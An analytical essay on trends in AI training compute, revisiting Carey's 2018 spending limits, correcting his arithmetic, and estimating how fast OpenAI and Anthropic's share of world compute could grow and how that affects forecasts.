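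Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, replied that the trend would become unaffordable much earlier. Carey based the limit on what one organisation might spend on one experiment, rather than on the world's hardware budget. Carey put this at $20 billion for a technology company (about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google) and $200 billion for the US government (1% of GDP, the share that the Manhattan Project reached at its peak).

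Carey started from $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and assumed that the price of computing would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, reaching the company limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government limit in 5 to 6. Much cheaper specialised chips might add 3 to 4 years, so Carey estimated that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most.

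Carey's calculation contains a small error. Compute was growing tenfold every 0.97 years, but the formula uses 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year. With this corrected, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years and the company limit moves forward to 3.5 to 4.2 years, but the conclusion stays the same.

*On AI and Compute*, a commentary from March 2019, accepted Carey's argument and estimated that the trend had about two and a half years left. It noted that the estimate would be wrong if companies kept raising their research budgets.

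Growth in the compute used for training runs slowed sharply, though the spending limits don't seem to have been the direct cause. On Carey's figures, a run in early 2022 would have used about 1.1 × 10^27 operations. GPT-4.5's final run, which probably ended two and a half years later, in September 2024, used less than a quarter as many, about 2.6 × 10^26, assuming the middle values above and 40% of peak 16-bit speed. That is about 1,600 times AlphaGo Zero's total, which implies growth of 2.9-fold a year over seven years. Epoch AI puts the growth for leading language models at 4–5 times a year, still less than half the earlier rate.

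GPT-4.5's final training run cost about $390 million, or 2% of what Carey thought a company could spend on one experiment. Companies' total spending went far beyond that limit. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Amazon expected capital expenditures of $220 billion that year, more than Carey's limit for the US government. The companies spread this money over experiments, users and many models rather than spending it all on one run. Using a whole fleet for one run is also technically difficult, because the chips have to exchange data, often between distant sites.

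### Room to grow in 2026

In 2018, the hardware for the largest AI training run cost a few millionths of the world's yearly hardware budget. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 2.9 million H100e, or 18% of the running stock if the delay was one quarter. They could increase their share about fivefold before they used the whole stock.

Epoch AI illustrates how quickly this room could disappear. Suppose the two developers have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, and the time it takes to reach a given level is:

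years = ln(target share ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(developers' growth ÷ world growth)

The share doubles to 40% in 2.4 years (Epoch AI rounds this to 2.5) and reaches 80% in 4.8 years. The result is very sensitive to the two growth rates, as the other cases in this table show. Those cases use the recent estimate of 2.6-fold growth in world compute and OpenAI's growth in 2025 by each of the two methods.

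| Developers' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years from 20% to 40% | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 3.2 | 3 | 10.7 | 21.5 |

Evidence from 2026 makes the slowest case unlikely. Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of the year, up from about 2 or less. He estimated that they were taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and would take 40–50% in 2027. If they started with 18% of a stock that triples each year, their share at those rates would reach about 26% at the end of 2026 and 39% a year later. This growth is slightly faster than in Epoch AI's illustration, and the result is nearly the same if the stock grows only 2.6-fold each year.

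Anthropic and OpenAI can take a growing share because they earn more from each chip than other users do. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. It has committed $542–567 billion to future compute and infrastructure, but the contracts last from one to 20 years, so the total can't be converted into a yearly amount of hardware. OpenAI raised its compute target from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

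AI developers' share could level off well below 100% for several reasons. Google, Meta and Amazon need chips for their own products and may not rent out enough of them. Other firms can also make money by running open models when compute costs $10–15 million per megawatt per year, the usual price today. Patel thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt per year to obtain 70% of the world's compute in 2028. If safety concerns or regulation kept them from releasing their best models, they might not earn enough to pay that.

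If AI developers bid more than other buyers, their spending would also overstate their share of the hardware. Patel said SpaceX had been able to charge $25–40 million per megawatt for capacity it had already built.

### Predicting developers' compute from total spending

The developers' share adds another term to the growth rule:

growth in developers' compute = growth in world compute × growth in developers' share

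When AI developers' share of the world's compute is rising, total hardware spending predicts their compute poorly, even if dollars are converted to chips perfectly. In Epoch AI's illustration, world compute grows 81-fold in four years and the two developers' compute grows 256-fold. A forecast that held their share at 20% would be too low by a factor of 3.2.

Extrapolating the developers' own growth causes the opposite error later. If their share stops rising at 80% after 4.8 years, their compute can then only triple each year, along with everyone else's. By year seven, a forecaster who still assumed fourfold annual growth would overestimate their compute by a factor of about 1.9.

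Keeping up fourfold growth beyond that point would require the whole industry to grow that fast. If chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, spending would have to rise 3.1-fold each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $9.5 trillion in 2029, or nearly a tenth of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. Otherwise the developers' growth would slow to the industry's rate, and total spending would become a much better guide to how much compute they have, though not to how they divide it between research and serving users.
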